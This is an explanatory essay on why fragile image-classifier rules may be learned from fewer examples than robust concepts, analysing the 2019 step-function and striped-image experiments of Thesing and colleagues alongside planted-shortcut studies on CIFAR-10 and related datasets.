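# Sample complexity of stable and unstable classifiers: why a fragile rule can be learned from few examples while the robust concept needs many

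## Stable and fragile rules, and how many examples each needs

An image classifier is a program that learns from a training set of labelled pictures how to assign labels, such as "cat" or "fire truck". Several rules can label every training picture correctly, so the training set seldom determines which one the program learns. One rule may depend on the shape of the truck, as people intended, while another may depend on a faint pattern that happens to accompany trucks in the training pictures. If the program learns the second rule, a change too small for a person to see can reverse its answers.

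Neural networks, the layered functions with many adjustable weights that dominate image classification, often label ordinary pictures well but fail after tiny changes. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) conjectured that this happens because the fragile rule is simpler, so training finds it with less data. Testing that idea requires counting examples, which in turn requires a few definitions. A stable classifier keeps its label for an input under small perturbations, or changes to the input. An unstable or fragile classifier may change its label under a tiny perturbation even if it is accurate on ordinary inputs. The robust concept is the intended rule, whose labels don't change under small perturbations. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the intended concept.

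### Accuracy, perturbation size and sample complexity

A greyscale picture with d pixels is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), where 0 stands for black and 1 for white. A classifier is a function f that maps each x to a label, and y denotes the true label. Training examples come from a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), and later pictures come from a test distribution D′. In the simplest setting D′ = D, and any difference between them is called a distribution shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes shifts in how common each label is from shifts in what the pictures with a given label look like, which are the kind that make shortcuts fail.

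A perturbation r is a list of d numbers added to x. Its size has two common measures:

- largest change to any pixel: ‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|
- Euclidean length: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²)

The Euclidean length is between 1 and √d times the largest change. For instance, adding 0.01 to every pixel of a 32×32 picture gives a largest change of 0.01 and a length of 0.32. Neither measure always tracks human perception. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) drew a toy basketball and a toy soccer ball that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so changing each pixel by at most 0.11 can turn one object into the other.

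With a size limit ε in place, two kinds of accuracy follow:

- standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]
- robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(x + r) = y for every r of size at most ε ]

Both probabilities are taken over pictures from the test distribution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same pair, expressed as error rates. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because it requires a label that is both correct and unchanged under perturbation. The "adversarial accuracy" in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) is instead the share of inputs whose label stays the same under perturbation, whether or not the label is right. A classifier that answers "vertical" to everything would score 100% on that measure.

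Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learning method needs to reach a stated accuracy with high probability:

n(α, δ) = the smallest n for which P[ error of the learned classifier ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ

This probability is over the random draw of the n training examples. The tolerated error is α, and δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky draw. Replacing standard error with robust error gives the sample complexity of robust learning. The formal definition in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) also requires the guarantee to hold for every data distribution, and it compares the learned classifier with the best one in a fixed family. The choice between one distribution and all of them matters because Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning for one particular distribution,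 while Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that it needs no more in the worst case over all distributions.

### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues built a set of pictures that a fragile rule and a stable rule both classify perfectly, and both rules are simple enough to write down. Each picture has √d × √d pixels and contains one line, one pixel wide, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They then add a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. The background pixels have value a in a vertical picture and −a in a horizontal one, and the line pixels have values 1 + a and 1 − a respectively.

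A person would sort these pictures by the direction of the line. The following linear rule ignores direction:

f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d − 1, with "vertical" for positive values and "horizontal" for negative ones

A line in either direction adds √d to the sum of the pixels. The constant adds d·a in a vertical picture and −d·a in a horizontal one. So f equals (√d + d·a)/√d − 1 = √d·a on every vertical picture and −√d·a on every horizontal one. The rule therefore makes no errors whenever a is above zero.

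It is also easy to defeat. Subtracting a from every pixel of a vertical picture lowers f to exactly 0, and any further step in that direction flips the label. This perturbation has length √(d·a²) = √d·a. No shorter perturbation works, because a perturbation r changes f by (r₁ + … + r_d)/√d, which never exceeds the length of r.

In a 32×32 picture with a = 0.01, flipping the linear rule's output takes a perturbation of length 0.32, which changes no pixel by more than 0.01. That is about 4% of the distance between a vertical and a horizontal picture, which is about 7.9. The two lines cross at one pixel, leaving 31 pixels in each line that the other doesn't cover. Each of these 62 pixels differs by about 1 between the pictures, and the squared differences over the whole picture add up to 62.4. Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged if it is no longer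 than a tenth of the typical distance to the nearest picture of the other class. For these pictures that limit is 0.79, more than twice the length needed for the flip.

No linear rule that classifies without errors is more stable than the one above. For any such rule, the average distance from a picture to the boundary is at most half the distance between the average vertical picture and the average horizontal one. Those two averages differ by 2a at each pixel, so half the distance between them is √d·a, which the rule above already achieves.

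When a = 0, only the direction of the line distinguishes the classes, and no linear rule can separate them. Every pixel lies on exactly one vertical line and one horizontal line, so the average of all vertical pictures and the average of all horizontal pictures are the same uniform grey, with value 1/√d at each pixel. A linear rule that was positive on every vertical picture and negative on every horizontal picture would have to be both positive and negative on that shared average.

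A quadratic rule escapes the contradiction because it multiplies pixels together and so can register which of them are bright at the same time. For 2×2 pictures, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, Fawzi and colleagues give

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

This adds the products of vertical neighbours and subtracts those of horizontal neighbours. It equals (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), so any constant added to all four pixels cancels. The value is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal lines for any a, and flipping the classification takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, about 0.71. With a = 0.01, flipping the linear rule's classification of the same pictures takes a perturbation of length 0.02.

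The idea extends to pictures of any size. The rule adds the squares of the column sums and subtracts the squares of the row sums. On 32×32 pictures, flipping its output takes a perturbation of length 3.9, which is half the distance between the classes and about twelve times the length needed to flip the linear rule.

Ordinary testing would not reveal the difference. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of it cancels in the sum. Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than the worst-case perturbation by a factor that grows like √d. In the line example with 2,500 pixels, they put this factor at 15 or more.

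The link between flexibility and stability is weaker on real pictures. The same researchers trained several classifiers on 2,000 handwritten 4s and 5s, with a typical distance of 0.72 between the classes. A linear classifier had a test error of 7.0% and flipped at an average perturbation of 0.08, while the most flexible one had an error of 0.5% and flipped at 0.32. But on photographs of airplanes and automobiles, where the distance was 0.39, every classifier flipped between 0.03 and 0.06, including flexible ones that labelled about 85% of test pictures correctly. Training may therefore return a fragile rule even when a flexible family may contain a stable one.

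### Counting examples on the line pictures

For a fixed a, there are only 64 different 32×32 pictures, 32 in each class, which is few enough to work out some sample complexities by hand.

A method that uses only the sum of the pixels has to find a cut-off between the two classes. Vertical pictures sum to 42.24 and horizontal ones to 21.76, so one picture of each class is enough to place the cut-off halfway, at 32, which separates the classes without error. The chance that n random pictures all come from one class is 2^(1−n), which drops below 1% at n = 8, so the fragile rule needs eight examples for δ = 0.01.

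The number of examples needed to learn the line's direction depends heavily on the method. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training pictures and copies the label of the closest one. Two parallel lines share no pixel and lie 8.0 apart, while crossing lines lie 7.9 apart. So if a line is missing from the training set, the closest stored picture has the wrong direction whenever the set contains any picture of the other class. The classifier therefore has to see all 64 pictures, which takes about 560 random draws at the same δ. A method that already compares columns with rows needs only one example, to learn which outcome goes with which label. A linear method cannot learn the direction at a = 0 from any number of examples.

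The claim that the robust concept needs more data than the shortcut is incomplete without a specified learning method. For neural networks, researchers cannot determine the number of examples needed directly from the architecture, so they have to measure it or prove bounds on it.

### Two kinds of fragility

The linear rule fails under small perturbations, and also when the added constant stops matching the label. Suppose the test distribution reverses the constant, so vertical pictures carry −a and horizontal ones +a. The lines have not changed, and a person would not notice the difference, but f now equals −√d·a on vertical pictures and √d·a on horizontal ones, so standard accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Thesing and colleagues saw the same drop in a trained network, on 32×32 pictures of wider stripes with a = 0.01.

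In this example the two failures are closely related, because reversing the constant changes each pixel by only 0.02. In general, a classifier can have one without the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes features of ordinary photographs that correlate with the label across the whole distribution, including test pictures, even though a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. A classifier built on such features does well on an ordinary test set but fails under small perturbations.

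Backgrounds are the opposite case. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the Waterbirds dataset as its standard illustration. In the dataset's training pictures, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A change of one hundredth per pixel does not turn a lake into a forest, so a rule that actually relied on the background would be stable, but it would still mislabel a duck photographed on land.

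A remedy for one failure can worsen the other. Adversarial training fits a network to the worst perturbation found for each example instead of the example itself. Earlier work found that this can increase reliance on spurious features such as backgrounds, and Wang and colleagues looked for exceptions. They fitted a linear classifier to simulated data with one core feature and one spurious feature, perturbed the data against that classifier, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, perturbations with a limit on the change to each coordinate made the second classifier rely on it less. When the correlation was extreme, they did so only if the classes were easier to separate by the core feature than by the spurious one. These results concern linear classifiers on Gaussian data, but they are reason enough to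 state which of the two failures any given shortcut produces.

### Two questions

The conjecture that fragile rules win because they need fewer examples joins two questions:

1. How many examples does a given method need to learn each rule when that rule is the only one available?
2. Which rule does training produce when both fit the training set?

To measure how many examples it takes to learn orientation alone, one sets a to zero, so that nothing else predicts the label. To measure how many it takes to learn the constant alone, one keeps the constant tied to the label and draws the direction of each line at random. In both cases, one increases the number of examples until accuracy reaches the target. A different experiment shows which rule the classifier uses when both fit the training data. One trains it on pictures where both rules are correct, then tests it on pictures where they disagree,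 such as vertical lines carrying −a.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these features and scored the answers against each feature in turn. A network that follows one feature completely scores 100% on that feature and at chance (one third, with three classes) on the others. All three types of network scored near 100% on colour, and two of them scored at chance on the other features.

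When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the competing features, the networks used size instead. Size was therefore learnable from pictures of this kind, but the networks did not use it while colour was available. This shows that once a training set is large enough to learn either rule, the number of examples each rule needs does not determine which one the network learns. More pictures of the same kind give no reason to switch, because the two rules agree on all of them. Only a counterexample, a training picture on which the shortcut and the true label disagree, counts against the shortcut.

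The inference also fails in the other direction. A network can learn the shortcut even if the intended concept doesn't need more examples, because other factors can affect which rule it learns. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that networks favoured a low-level pattern over symbols when both were equally present. It suggests training time as a possible explanation, because learning the symbols alone took by far the most passes through the data. But a rule that takes many passes to learn doesn't necessarily need many examples, since the passes can repeat over a small training set.

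A feature's prominence in the picture also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied prominence separately from how well the feature predicts the label, and found that deep networks relied on shortcuts more than a statistically optimal classifier would. The order of training can matter too. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks relied less on a texture shortcut if it had predicted the label poorly early in training, but later training on shortcut-rich pictures quickly undid the benefit.

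## The 2019 experiments on a step function and on striped images

The conjecture of Thesing and colleagues rests on two small experiments, one on points in the plane and one on striped pictures. The conjecture holds that current training forces a network to learn a "false structure" in place of the intended rule. It makes three claims about the false structure:

- success: it agrees with the intended rule often enough to give high accuracy
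- instability: small perturbations change its labels
- simplicity: it is simpler than the intended rule, so a network needs less data to learn it and training arrives at it more easily

In the third claim, "less data" concerns sample complexity, while "arrives at it more easily" concerns which rule training picks.

In a thought experiment, a woman in a foreign country learns the local word for "fire truck" from photographs, and every photograph of a fire truck also contains a small blue line. If she concludes that the word means "blue line", she will fail to recognize fire trucks without one. This is a failure under a change of distribution, since the line is clearly visible.

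The formal definition starts from a set M of possible inputs, an intended rule f that labels them, and a training set T that leaves out part of M. A false structure relative to T is a rule g such that

- g(x) = f(x) for every x in T
- g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one x in M outside T

Each label must also stand for a different property under g than under f, such as "contains a blue line" rather than "contains a fire truck".

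Under this definition, a false structure need not be unstable or simple. A rule that sorts birds by their background is a false structure if it fits every training picture, even though tiny perturbations don't change the labels it gives. With two classes, a false structure exists for every training set that leaves out at least one input, because copying f and reversing its label on a single unseen input is enough to create one. Thesing and colleagues point out that the probability of the inputs on which g and f disagree would measure how bad a false structure is, but they don't pursue this. The existence of false structures is therefore not evidence for the conjecture, and any evidence has to concern the three claims.

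Thesing and colleagues don't expect a mathematical proof of the conjecture, because real training only approximates the best network, and they compare it to a postulate in physics. They start from an instability theorem. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved a later form of it in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. Thesing and colleagues also cite findings that networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, that changing one pixel can flip a label, and that a single nearly invisible perturbation can change more than 90% of the labels in a test set. These findings support the claim about instability, but none of them shows how many training examples a network needs, so the claim about data depends on the two experiments.

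### Experiment I: a step function with a faint cue

Each input in the first experiment is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and the intended label depends only on x₁:

f_a(x) = ⌈a/x₁⌉ mod 2, with a = 20

The label is 1 if 20/x₁, rounded up, is odd and 0 if it is even. The constant a here is unrelated to the brightness constant in the line pictures. A second setting, K = 26, fixes the lower end of the range at 20/27, so x₁ runs from about 0.741 to 1. The rounded values then run from 21 to 27, which divides the range into seven intervals labeled 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The intervals are between 0.028 and 0.048 wide.

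All training samples lie at least 0.01 from the nearest jump. Samples in neighbouring intervals are therefore at least 0.02 apart, and changing x₁ by less than 0.01 cannot alter a sample's true label.

In the training sets with the cue, the second coordinate, x₂, is 0.0001 when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0, so the shortcut rule "answer 1 if x₂ is not 0" fits every sample. In the training sets without the cue, x₂ is always 0. Changing x₂ by 0.0001, a hundredth of the intended rule's margin, is enough to reverse the shortcut rule's answer. The shortcut rule also fails if the distribution changes in a way that removes the cue.

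Thesing and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 104 units, each of which outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs. They proved that this network can represent the step function without using x₂. Four hidden units can form a bump that equals 1 across one interval and falls to 0 inside the gaps on either side. Four intervals are labelled 1, so 16 units are enough.

To find out which rule a network had learned, they ran it over the whole range of x₁ twice, once with the cue and once with x₂ = 0. A network that follows the cue is correct in the first test and answers 0 everywhere in the second. One that has learned the step function is correct in both. They report four runs:

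| Training samples | Cue present in training | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one in each interval | yes | the cue |
| 5,000 | no | neither |
| 5,000 | yes | the cue |
| 10,000 | no | the step function |

Thesing and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether the 10,000 samples in the last run contained the cue. The headings above the plots and the sentence introducing the experiment describe samples without the cue, but the caption under the plots, the list of conclusions and the appendix describe samples with it.

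Their conclusions fit the results only if the 10,000-sample run was trained without the cue. They write that a network trained with the cue always learns the cue, however many samples it gets, and a run with the cue that learned the step function would refute this. They also conclude that 10,000 samples are enough to learn the step function and 5,000 are too few. The 5,000-sample run that learned neither rule had no cue, so this comparison makes sense only if the 10,000-sample run had none either.

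The cue-free networks could not learn the cue. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) analyses networks trained on data in which some coordinates are always zero. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on a coordinate that is always zero keep their random starting values. A cue-free network therefore responds to x₂ only through those random weights, and a value of 0.0001 has little effect unless the weights leading to the output have become very large.

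### Is the difference really about samples?

Of the two experiments, only Experiment I gives a sample count for each rule. Learning the cue took at most 7 samples, and learning the step function took between 5,000 and 10,000. Taken at face value, these counts mean that the intended rule needs about a thousand times as much data as the fragile one.

But a nearest-neighbour classifier can learn the step function from seven samples, one at the centre of each interval, so the function does not inherently require thousands. The point halfway between two neighbouring samples lies within about 0.001 of the jump, well inside the empty gap, so the classifier labels every point outside the gaps correctly. This holds even if the cue is present, because 0.0001 is negligible next to the distances along x₁.

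If the samples fall at random and each interval is equally likely, 43 draws are enough to hit all seven intervals with 99% probability. Nine draws, about a fifth as many, are enough to see both values of the cue.

The extra 5,000 samples also add very little information. A set of 5,000 already puts about 714 samples in each interval, less than 0.00004 apart on average. The positions of the jumps are uncertain only within the gaps, where the larger set has no samples either.

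Doubling the samples also doubled the number of weight updates. Thesing and colleagues ran every network for 30,000 passes over its training set. On the larger sets they updated the weights after every 50 samples, making 3 million updates for 5,000 samples and 6 million for 10,000. The smaller set might have been sufficient with a longer run. Their early tests also suggest that training was the obstacle, because the step function became substantially harder to learn with fewer hidden units, even though 16 units can represent it.

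Chance could also explain the difference. The starting weights and the samples were random, and the paper reports only one network for each training set. Thesing and colleagues warn that a rerun may give slightly different results, and they leave open how often a network learns a false structure. If cue-free training succeeded half the time at both sizes, a quarter of paired runs would fail at 5,000 samples and succeed at 10,000. The paper also gives plots instead of error rates, so it doesn't quantify how far the network trained on 5,000 samples was from the step function.

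The experiment gives even less evidence about which rule a network learns when both are available. The two runs with the cue used 7 and 5,000 samples, and networks without the cue didn't learn the step function at either size. The network may therefore have learned the cue only because it couldn't learn the step function. A fair test would use 10,000 samples with the cue. The caption mentions this run, but the headings do not. The claim that the cue wins "even with an excessive amount of samples" therefore goes beyond the reported runs.

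### A cue of 0.0001 needs large weights

The cue is a simple rule to state, but a network needs large weights to use it. To give the right label a probability of 99% in both classes, the network's raw output must change by about 9.2 from one class to the other. For the cue, this change must happen as x₂ goes from 0 to 0.0001, a slope of 92,000. For the step function, it can spread across a gap of 0.02, a slope of 460, but the network must produce six such changes in alternating directions.

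Thesing and colleagues used TensorFlow, which by default initializes the weights of this network between −0.24 and 0.24. If all 104 hidden units contribute equally to the output, the weights that connect x₂ to the output have to grow to about 30.

The training method makes this possible. In plain gradient descent, each update moves a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The gradient for a first-layer weight on x₂ contains x₂ as a factor, so it is thousands of times smaller than that for a weight on x₁. Thesing and colleagues used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and so largely offsets the cue's small size. At the default setting, a weight can move by roughly 0.001 per update, whichever input it belongs to. The seven-sample run had 30,000 updates, just enough to take a weight to about 30.

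With plain gradient descent at the same step size, the weights on x₂ would hardly move in 30,000 updates, so the network would probably not learn the cue in that time. The preference for the cue could therefore depend on using Adam. Thesing and colleagues report no runs with another optimizer, and their appendix doesn't mention rescaling the inputs. Rescaling both coordinates to the same spread, a common preparation step, would multiply the cue by about 20,000 and make it much easier to learn with either optimizer.

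### Experiment II: stripes with a brightness constant

The second experiment uses 32×32 greyscale images, each with a light stripe three pixels wide on a dark background. The stripes are thicker versions of the lines in Fawzi and colleagues' pictures. The intended rule is the same, and the images have the same kind of brightness constant a, which is positive for vertical stripes and negative for horizontal ones.

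A three-pixel stripe fits into 30 positions in each direction, so there are 60 pictures for each value of a. Thesing and colleagues trained a network on all 60 with a = 0.01.

The sum of the pixels separates the two classes. The stripe covers 3 × 32 = 96 pixels and contributes 96 to the sum. The constant applies to all 1,024 pixels, so it adds or subtracts 10.24:

- vertical: 96 + 10.24 = 106.24
- horizontal: 96 − 10.24 = 85.76

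A cut-off at 96 classifies all 60 pictures correctly, and all of them wrongly if the constant changes sign.

The network was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the picture and applied the same weights at every position. It had two layers of 5×5 filters, 24 in the first and 48 in the second, followed by two ordinary layers. In total it had about 60,000 adjustable weights, or about a thousand for each training picture.

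Thesing and colleagues tested it on pairs of sets with 1,000 pictures each. In one set of each pair the constant had the same sign as in training, and in the other it had the opposite sign. They drew a at random from a narrow range and repeated the test for four ranges:

| Range of a | Accuracy, constant as in training | Accuracy, constant reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0.0% |
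| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

The first row is strong evidence that this network followed the constant and ignored the direction of the stripe. Turning a training picture into one from the reversed set changes each pixel by at most 0.02. The network got every reversed picture wrong, and a random set of 1,000 pictures almost certainly includes all 60 stripe placements. Its robust accuracy on its own training pictures is therefore 0% when each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.02.

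The lower rows show that the network did not learn exactly the pixel-sum rule. With a cut-off at 96, that rule would score 100% and 0% in every row, because a vertical picture with the training sign sums to more than 96 whenever a is above zero. Even at a = 0.006, the sums are 102.14 and 89.86, which fall on either side of the cut-off.

A different cut-off doesn't fit the table either. If the cut-off were higher than 96, vertical pictures with a weak constant would fall below it. To explain the errors in the third row, it would have to exceed the sum of some vertical picture with a above 0.007. Every vertical picture in the fourth row has a smaller sum, so the network would misclassify all of them and its accuracy would drop to about 50%, but it scored 98.5%. The same argument rules out a cut-off below 96, with horizontal pictures in place of vertical ones.

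So the network's answer must depend on something besides the sum, possibly the position of the stripe. Each of the 60 placements accounts for about 17 pictures in a set of 1,000, and the network made 13 errors in the third row and 15 in the fourth. These counts are consistent with the network mislabeling a single placement once the constant becomes weak enough, but Thesing and colleagues don't report which pictures it got wrong. They conclude only that the learned rule is probably close to the pixel sum.

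The outcome was also less regular than the exact 0% suggests. Thesing and colleagues ran the code "a few times" to get it, because some runs produced a slightly different rule that scored above 0% on the reversed pictures. They don't give the number of runs or the other scores. Training was also very short. The network made ten passes over a single batch of 60 pictures, which gave ten updates, and at Adam's default learning rate each weight could move by only about 0.01 in total. The result shows what the network learned first, and a longer run might have ended with a different mixture of the two rules.

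### The stripe experiment has no count for direction

Thesing and colleagues cite Experiment II in support of the simplicity claim because the network learned the false structure from only 60 pictures. But they report no run with a = 0, so we can't compare that number with how many pictures the network needs to learn direction.

This training set couldn't show that learning direction takes more than 60 pictures, because at a = 0 there are only 60 different pictures and the set contains them all. A difference between the two rules could appear only with fewer than 60 pictures, and Thesing and colleagues tried no smaller training set.

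The 100% accuracy is also less impressive because the training pictures cover every stripe position. Every test picture in the first row with the training sign differs from a training picture by at most 0.001 per pixel. The size of the test set adds little to the result, because no test picture has a stripe in a new position.

A convolutional network may learn the stripe's direction easily. A 5×5 filter is wide enough to cover the stripe and both of its edges, and a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one place responds to it everywhere. A few stripes in each direction might therefore be enough. If so, learning the direction needed hardly more examples than learning the constant, and the number of examples needed would not explain why the network used the constant.

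Removing the constant would still leave a fragile rule that classifies all 60 pictures correctly. For lines one pixel wide, no linear rule can distinguish the directions without the constant, but for stripes three pixels wide there is one. Give columns 3, 6, …, 30 a score of 11 and all other columns a score of −5. Score the rows in the same way. Then weight each pixel by

(score of its column − score of its row)/32

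In any three neighbouring columns, one score is 11 and two are −5, so they add up to 1. All 32 scores add up to 0. The weighted sum of the pixels is therefore 1 for every vertical stripe and −1 for every horizontal one. Adding a constant to the whole picture doesn't change this sum, so the rule would score 100% in both columns of the accuracy table. But changing each pixel by less than 0.005, up or down according to the sign of its weight, reverses the answer.

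A trained network may never learn such a rule. But because the rule exists, high accuracy at a = 0, or on pictures with the constant reversed, would not prove that a network had learned the robust concept. One would also have to search for small perturbations that flip the network's labels.

### Runs that would settle the matter

For the step function, the most useful addition would be a series of runs without the cue x₂, at training-set sizes from 7 to 10,000, with the same number of updates at every size and many random starts. If networks trained on 5,000 samples succeeded as often as those trained on 10,000, the reported difference would come from training time or luck. A second series would test the cue alone by having the labels follow x₂ but not depend on x₁. In a third, both x₁ and x₂ would predict the label, at sizes where networks reliably learn the step function without the cue.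 Repeating all three series with plain gradient descent would show how much the results depend on Adam.

The stripe experiment should test the network on stripe positions it hasn't seen. With a = 0, one could train on 5, 10 or 20 positions in each direction and test on the rest. Unseen positions would also be needed to measure how many examples the network needs to learn the constant alone, with stripe directions chosen at random. A final series, with both rules available, should continue training well beyond ten updates.

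If the simplicity claim is right, the constant-only networks should reach high accuracy with fewer pictures than the direction-only ones. If both kinds needed about the same number, and a network that could use either cue still relied on the constant, the explanation would have to lie in how training works.

Nobody appears to have published these runs, or a replication of the original ones. The most closely related work, *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016), set out to train convolutional networks to distinguish horizontal from vertical structures and to apply the distinction to unseen shapes. It predates the conjecture, so it was not a test of it. In the doctoral thesis *Stability and accuracy in compressive sensing and deep learning*, Antun listed the 2019 paper as still to be published, and no journal version seems to have followed.

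## Image experiments with planted shortcuts

The striped pictures of Thesing and colleagues belong to a common type of experiment, in which researchers plant a cue in the training pictures that predicts the label. The cue might be a coloured border or a single odd pixel. Because the researchers make the cue, they can control how often it matches the label and how easy it is to see.

In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, dog and ship. They tested their networks with the cue as in training, with the cues swapped between classes, and with no cue.

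The test with swapped cues measures whether a network follows the cue when it conflicts with the object, and a score near 0% means that it does. The test without the cue measures whether the network can label an image from the object alone. A network can pass the second test and fail the first if it recognizes the object but gives the cue more weight.

Removing the cue also makes the picture look unfamiliar. One cue that Malhotra and colleagues used was noise whose average brightness depended on the class. Their networks did worse on pictures with no noise than on pictures with the noise of a wrong class, even though the missing noise didn't point to any wrong answer. A low score without the cue can therefore overstate how much a network depended on it. A low score also doesn't prove that the network contains no information about the object. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins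 and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, could extract more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected.

### Correlation strength and counterexamples

Suppose a share λ of the training pictures contradicts the cue. Then only about λn of n pictures bear on the choice between the shortcut and the intended rule. The chance that a random training set contains no counterexample is

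(1 − λ)ⁿ

For λ = 1% and n = 300, this chance is about 5%, and it falls below 1% at n = 459. If λ = 0, the chance is 1 for every n, so no number of pictures can separate the two rules.

A counterexample rules out the pure shortcut but not a shortcut with exceptions. A network with many more weights than training pictures can follow the cue wherever it gives the right label and memorize the labels of the remaining pictures. That rule fits the whole training set but fails when the cue disappears. The formula therefore shows when the data begin to favour the intended rule, but not when a network will learn it.

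Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, measured how the outcome changes with the correlation. They assigned a border colour to each CIFAR-10 class and put a border four pixels wide on every training picture. The border had the colour of the picture's class with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise, so λ = 1 − ρ. They trained a convolutional network with six convolutional layers for 200 passes over the data, then tested it on clean pictures, which have no border:

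| Correlation ρ | Expected counterexamples in 50,000 pictures | Odds in favour of the colour's class | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 9 to 1 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 36 to 1 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 171 to 1 | 58.5% |
| 1 | 0 | unlimited | 10.2% |

The odds that a colour appears with its own class rather than a given other class are 9ρ/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 1, clean accuracy was at chance level for ten classes. The network could have learned the objects as well as the colours, since both predicted the label perfectly, but the clean test shows no sign that it did. The result at ρ = 0.95 is more relevant to sample size. The training set contained about 250 counterexamples per class, but clean accuracy was still about 20 percentage points lower than at ρ = 0.5 because the counterexamples made up only a small share of the set.

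The setup makes the individual percentages hard to interpret. If the border overwrites the edge of the 32×32 picture, it hides 448 of the 1,024 pixels, so the clean test images include parts of the scene that the network never saw in training. This handicap is the same in every row, so it can't explain the decline. The sweep also has no run without a shortcut, which would require ρ = 0.1, where the colour carries no information about the class. Truong and Truong call ρ = 0.5 a weak shortcut, but each colour is then still nine times as common in its own class as in any other.

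At ρ = 0.95, four runs gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points. According to a caption in the paper, every correlation had three runs, but the paper's total of 13 runs allows only one at each of the other values. The 3.4-point difference between the first two rows could therefore be chance, but the later drops are too large for that.

The 58.5% figure also depends on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. The sweep used a weight decay of 0.1. With weaker weight decay and the same correlation, clean accuracy was between 58% and 69%. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that a shortcut label is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the true label.

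Training pictures without the cue can push a network towards the intended rule even if no picture contradicts the cue. Malhotra and colleagues gave only some training pictures a pixel whose position and colour depended on the class. The pixel always matched the correct class, but the network had to label the other pictures by their content. When 90% of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network that never saw the pixel. Accuracy was still below that level when 70% of the training pictures had the pixel.

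If 90% of 50,000 training pictures contain the pixel, about 5,000 do not. It would be useful to compare the network with one trained on those 5,000 alone. If the second network also reached about 70% accuracy, the pixel would only have made the other 45,000 pictures useless for learning the objects. If it did better, training on those 45,000 pictures would have made the first network worse at recognizing the objects.

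A network can learn the cue itself from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few pictures from one class, in datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures. They counted the test pictures for which adding the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole picture, one to three training pictures with the pattern were enough to raise this count significantly in all three datasets, for both classes they tried in each. Patterns spread over many pixels, like the brightness constant in the striped pictures, were generally easier to learn than small ones.

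These counts are not sample complexities in the sense used so far, because a rise of 0.1 in a probability need not change the label. The strong noise pattern is also plainly visible, so the shortcut fails when the distribution changes, but not necessarily under small perturbations. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn a shortcut without losing the intended rule, because accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test pictures but fell significantly on those with the pattern.

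*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same separation for a more common cue. In its experiment, a growing share of CIFAR-10's dog pictures had a coloured patch. The network soon mistook ships with the patch for dogs, but kept recognizing dogs without the patch until the share became extremely high.

### More pictures at the same correlation

Truong and Truong varied ρ at a fixed n, which changes both the share and the number of counterexamples. Few published planted-cue experiments vary n alone, and most fix n and vary something else.

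Hermann and colleagues are an exception because they measured how many examples each rule needs on its own. They trained some networks to name the shape and others to name the texture in pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, using between 5% and 100% of the available training pictures.

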